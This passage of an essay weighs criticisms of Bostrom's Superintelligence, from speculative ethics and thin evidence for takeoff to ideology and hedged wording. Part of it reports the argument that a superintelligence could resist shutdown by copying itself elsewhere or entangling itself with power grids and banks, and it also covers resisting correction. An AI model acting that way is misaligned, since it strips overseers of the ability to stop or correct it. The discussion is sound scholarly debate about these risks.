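The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in the same journal in 2008, and Bostrom cites her reply in the book. She was not a neutral party, since a seminar notice, Oxford Martin School's *Rebecca Roache, Future of Humanity Institute, and Janet Radcliffe Richards*, lists her under Bostrom's institute. She argued that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave scientists without guidance and would have to give up some of their most important projects. She thought they should work on what is most valuable, even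 if it is not what is most likely. Under ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, a bad enough outcome is worth preparing for even when it is improbable. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can bring up values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

Roache's principle can be expressed as a calculation of expected deaths. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected loss of 80 million lives, too many to dismiss as a distraction. But an ethicist deciding how to spend the year also needs to know how far a year's work would lower that 1%. The calculation also stops separating serious dangers from fantasies when the stakes are large enough. With Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ possible future lives, even a danger with a probability of one in 10⁵⁰ means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

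Roache's reply therefore supports the claim on page 21 much better than the one on page 260. To accept the phrase "essential task", a reader must either believe that disaster is substantially probable or be willing to count people who may never exist. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reaches about the right conclusion. He thinks Bostrom has demolished the view that people can ignore the subject, and that an intelligence explosion is well worth researching today, "if not necessarily" the essential task of our age.

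Nordmann allows some exceptions. Philosophers may use wild scenarios as thought experiments, as long as they don't believe them, and a vision of the future deserves scrutiny when it guides research that already has funding. In 2007 hardly anyone had money to build a superintelligence. By December 2026 several companies had made it their declared aim, so the subject now deserves scrutiny by his standard.

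Bostrom was also too quick to dismiss one extrapolation, which was too early but not absurd. According to the minutes of a workshop, brain–computer interfaces had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and might match natural speech by 2020. He replied that no existing trend led there. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, between two-fifths and half the speed of ordinary conversation.

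The claim that worry about distant dangers takes attention away from present ones can be partly tested with evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call it the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and find little support for it. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute this more to the success of ChatGPT than to talk of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew.

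One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their evidence shows only that attention to present harms didn't fall, and it might otherwise have grown faster. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who apply Nordmann's criticism to AI, think politicians and the public have limited attention, so whatever they give to one future they take from something else. Neither group measured how much attention moved.

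### Assumptions with little data behind them

A second objection concerns the evidence for the argument's premises:

1. Bostrom's conclusion depends on assumptions about how intelligence grows and how much power it brings.
2. Few data support those assumptions.
3. He words them so tentatively that hardly any observation could refute them.
4. So the careful wording gives his conclusion more credibility than the evidence does.

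Davis (2014) argues for the first two steps in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. A computer scientist at New York University, he calls the book's first three chapters the best survey of their material he has seen, so he doesn't think Bostrom ignores evidence where it exists. His complaint is about the rest of the book. Bostrom's differential equations treat intelligence as a single quantity with almost no upper limit. Davis expects him to defend this assumption as a simplification, but points out that the case for a fast rise is much weaker without it.

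He also doubts that making a human-level machine faster and bigger would produce a superintelligence. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long. This is a good point about what a machine can think of, but it matters less in a race, where a project that does ten years' work in one year will beat its rivals even if they could have had all the same ideas.

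Davis also questions whether greater intelligence would bring greater power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave human beings enormous control over the world, but Davis replies that the much larger increase before human beings appeared had no such effect. Bostrom's comparison suggests that a superintelligence might be to people as people are to mice. Davis asks what would happen if it were more like an elephant to a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but poses little threat to it.

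Brundage, who likes the book, reports similar doubts from others. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on it, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. Her finding casts some doubt on Bostrom's takeoff formula, in which more effort means faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that growing complexity might one day stall AI research, and that it could also explain why whales are not superintelligent despite their large brains. Eight years later, Bengio was himself writing about the catastrophic risks of AI.

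A machine-learning researcher who worked through the book compared self-improving machines to early toolmaking. Engineers used machines to make more accurate parts, then used those parts to build more accurate machines. This never led to perfect accuracy, because each gain was harder than the last and nobody can shave half an atom off a screw. Self-improving machines may face similar limits. That would rule out unlimited growth, but a limit far above the human level would still leave room for a superintelligence.

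The same researcher objected to Bostrom's technical vocabulary. "Bayesian rational agent" has a precise meaning in statistics and AI, but Bostrom uses it in much looser arguments, where it can irritate specialists and make a weak step seem technical to general readers. This is a better example of prose standing in for evidence than his hedges, which at least show readers that a claim is uncertain.

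Missing data are a problem throughout the field. Bareis and colleagues searched two large research databases and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed the chips, money, institutions or politics that any powerful AI would depend on, and many estimated dates and probabilities instead.

The third step, about refutation, is weaker than it looks. Brundage agrees that *Superintelligence* is highly tentative, but he thinks this is appropriate at such an early stage of research. A claim about one future event is also hard to test however the author words it, and replacing the hedges with numbers wouldn't help much. If Bostrom had put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, a critic had put it at 1%, and no catastrophe happened, the odds favoring the critic's estimate over his would rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

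Some parts of the argument are easier to test. Davis thought that understanding human ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI, and that a machine would need to understand it anyway to manipulate people. He proposed instructing the machine to do nothing that a list of admirable dead people would have "mostly seriously disapproved of". He specified dead people because Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate the preferences of living ones. Davis saw little difficulty in getting a machine that understood morality to behave morally.

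Bostrom was right that an AI could understand human values. Today's models can explain quite well what Gandhi would have thought of a given plan. But developers still can't guarantee that a model will act on the values it describes, and Bostrom warned that an AI could understand values without being motivated by them.

Davis also recommended an off switch that the machine couldn't reach, perhaps attached to a small grenade. Swoboda and colleagues respond to the more general idea that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. They argue that a superintelligence would foresee any attempt to turn it off. It might copy itself elsewhere, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause great damage.

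They derive most of these abilities from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but the definition only establishes what would qualify as a superintelligence, not whether intelligence would be enough to protect it from a grenade. Copying itself elsewhere is at least a familiar ability for software, if someone has connected it to a network. They are more convincing about the chance to stop before anyone builds the machine, because they have a real example. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory joined.

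### Ideology, religion and control of the debate

Some critics care less about missing evidence than about what they think the sober wording conceals. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that a "veneer of scientific rigor and rationality" in studies of existential risk gives technology companies a respectability they often don't deserve. Grba thinks the veneer hides transhumanism, a form of utilitarianism that adds up happiness across all times and places, and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the very distant future. Bareis and colleagues cite a related argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the debate to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism. Bostrom has been involved in several of them.

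Grba also repeats the suggestion that in many such stories one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning. This doesn't work for Bostrom's oracle, which, unlike a deity, has operators who reset it after every answer (p. 146).

Other parts of the criticism are mistaken. Bostrom spends chapter 2 explaining how a superintelligence would emerge, in pages that even Davis admired, though Grba says he never explains it. Grba also says Bostrom assumes that any intelligent being will seek to dominate, because evolution shaped animals that way, but the instrumental convergence thesis applies to a machine whether or not it evolved.

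Davis has a better example of religion presented as philosophy. In chapter 9, Bostrom considers whether a machine might behave well if it suspected that it was in a simulation whose makers would punish it for misbehaving. Davis sees this as belief in a God who punishes sin, restated for modern philosophers, and thinks it faces the traditional objection that nobody has good grounds for thinking that the maker rewards virtue. The comparison is fair, although Bostrom's idea requires only that the machine be unsure whether such makers exist.

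The usual reply is that an argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Isaac Newton practised alchemy, for example, but that is no objection to his optics. Grba brings up a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, and considers his 2023 apology inadequate. The email is a reason to think worse of Bostrom, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would resist correction.

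An author's commitments matter where readers have to rely on the author's judgement. When Bostrom says that the alternative views are "substantially worse" (p. viii), he gives no reasons, so it helps to know what he hoped for and which friends he had been arguing with. His commitments also matter to his account of the stakes, because his largest totals count people who would exist only in computers. But a reader who rejects all these commitments and simply prefers not to die still has reason to worry about a machine with great power and the wrong goals.

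Bostrom was also open about his background. He published transhumanist essays under his own name and talked about his past at length to Khatchadourian. But in the book he dropped the movement's vocabulary and never told readers that he had helped to lead it. Medical journals make authors declare their interests in the article itself, because few readers would look elsewhere. By that standard, Bostrom should have added a sentence to his preface disclosing his role in the movement.

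His dry manner can also make his views hard to discern. In a 2019 paper he describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while "freedom officers" watch for people about to cause a catastrophe. Grba thinks Bostrom presents this without irony. Bostrom does write that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose, but a reader could easily miss the remark or wonder how far it distances him from the idea.

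Other critics say that talk of extinction lets a small group control the debate. Drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they ask whether those who warn of extinction say what is true, mean what they say and respect the norms that bind everyone affected. They think the warnings fail all three tests. Heads of AI companies, for example, warn of extinction while building the technology, and the British government disbanded an independent advisory board on AI ethics in September 2023 while putting a technology investor in charge of its new AI taskforce.

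These critics' weakest argument is about whether Bostrom's claims are true. They argue that intelligence is not a property of matter alone, so nobody can expect to build it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only performance, so they could be right about minds without refuting his argument. On sincerity, they admit they can't know anyone's motives. Bostrom was not selling an AI product in 2014, though he benefited from the attention. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of Elon Musk's donation to AI safety research was to go to a centre that Bostrom led.

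The group is also less united and less powerful than its critics suggest. Bareis and colleagues point out that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning to the European Parliament in 2023. But California's governor vetoed the bill that they treat as a prototype for national law. They also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who moved the subject to the centre of American policy, although he has publicly ridiculed the fear that AI will kill everyone.

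Grba makes a more practical complaint, that most scholars in the field are white men from wealthy countries at well-funded institutions. Analytic prose may add to this problem, because people without philosophical training can find it hard to join in. These are good reasons to bring other people into the debate, but they aren't evidence that the danger is unreal.

### The charge of timidity

Khatchadourian made nearly the opposite complaint when he suspected Bostrom of "a fear of being forthright". On this view, if Bostrom thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, he should have said so, and his qualifiers let readers treat an emergency as a puzzle. Advocates of blunt warning, such as Yudkowsky and Soares in their 2025 book, think soft words mislead people when the danger is extreme.

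This criticism is fair only if Bostrom believed more than he wrote. In 2002 he put the chance of all existential disasters combined at 25% or more, and his book reports a figure of 17% from experts. Both figures are consistent with his privately believing in 2014 that the probability was perhaps a fifth or a third, though they don't prove it. If he did believe that, "could easily" describes his view about right, whereas "will" would have been false.

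The hedges didn't make every reader complacent, either. Davis noticed that Bostrom doesn't commit to a probability, but thought that "the tone of the book suggests" at least one half, which is higher than any number Bostrom gives in the main argument.

There is also a general case for matching words to confidence. A doctor who thinks a lump has a 20% chance of being cancer shouldn't tell the patient that it is cancer, even to get her to come back for tests. If doctors did this routinely, four out of five such warnings would be false, and patients would learn to ignore them. Governments, too, have to choose among many dangers, and they can't do it sensibly if every campaigner turns a 20% chance into a certainty. This applies even to someone warning of extinction, who might reply that he has no later reputation to protect because there will be only one such event.

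The doctor can also express uncertainty without being vague. "There is a one in five chance that this will kill everyone" is hedged but direct. Bostrom's critics would have a stronger case if they criticized his vagueness instead of his caution.

Bareis and colleagues distrust people who give probability estimates. They think such estimates carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" that makes those people look like experts on the future. One of the papers they read suggests that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Davis, by contrast, remarks on Bostrom's failure to give a number. An author could address both concerns by printing the estimate with its assumptions, so that readers could see how much it would change if an assumption were wrong.

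Bostrom's recommendations are easier to criticize as timid. Brundage found the last chapters clear but abstract. Bostrom says society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones (p. 230), but gives little guidance on which are which or how to do either. He also wants AI projects to collaborate, but doesn't explain how to persuade competing companies to do so.

Davis, who thought the danger exaggerated, was willing to go further. He didn't object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, modeled on the Asilomar guidelines that biologists used to restrict their own DNA research in the 1970s. He added that such rules wouldn't need to affect any research for the foreseeable future, which made them easy to support in 2014. He objected instead to Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence was coming and that people could only prepare for it.
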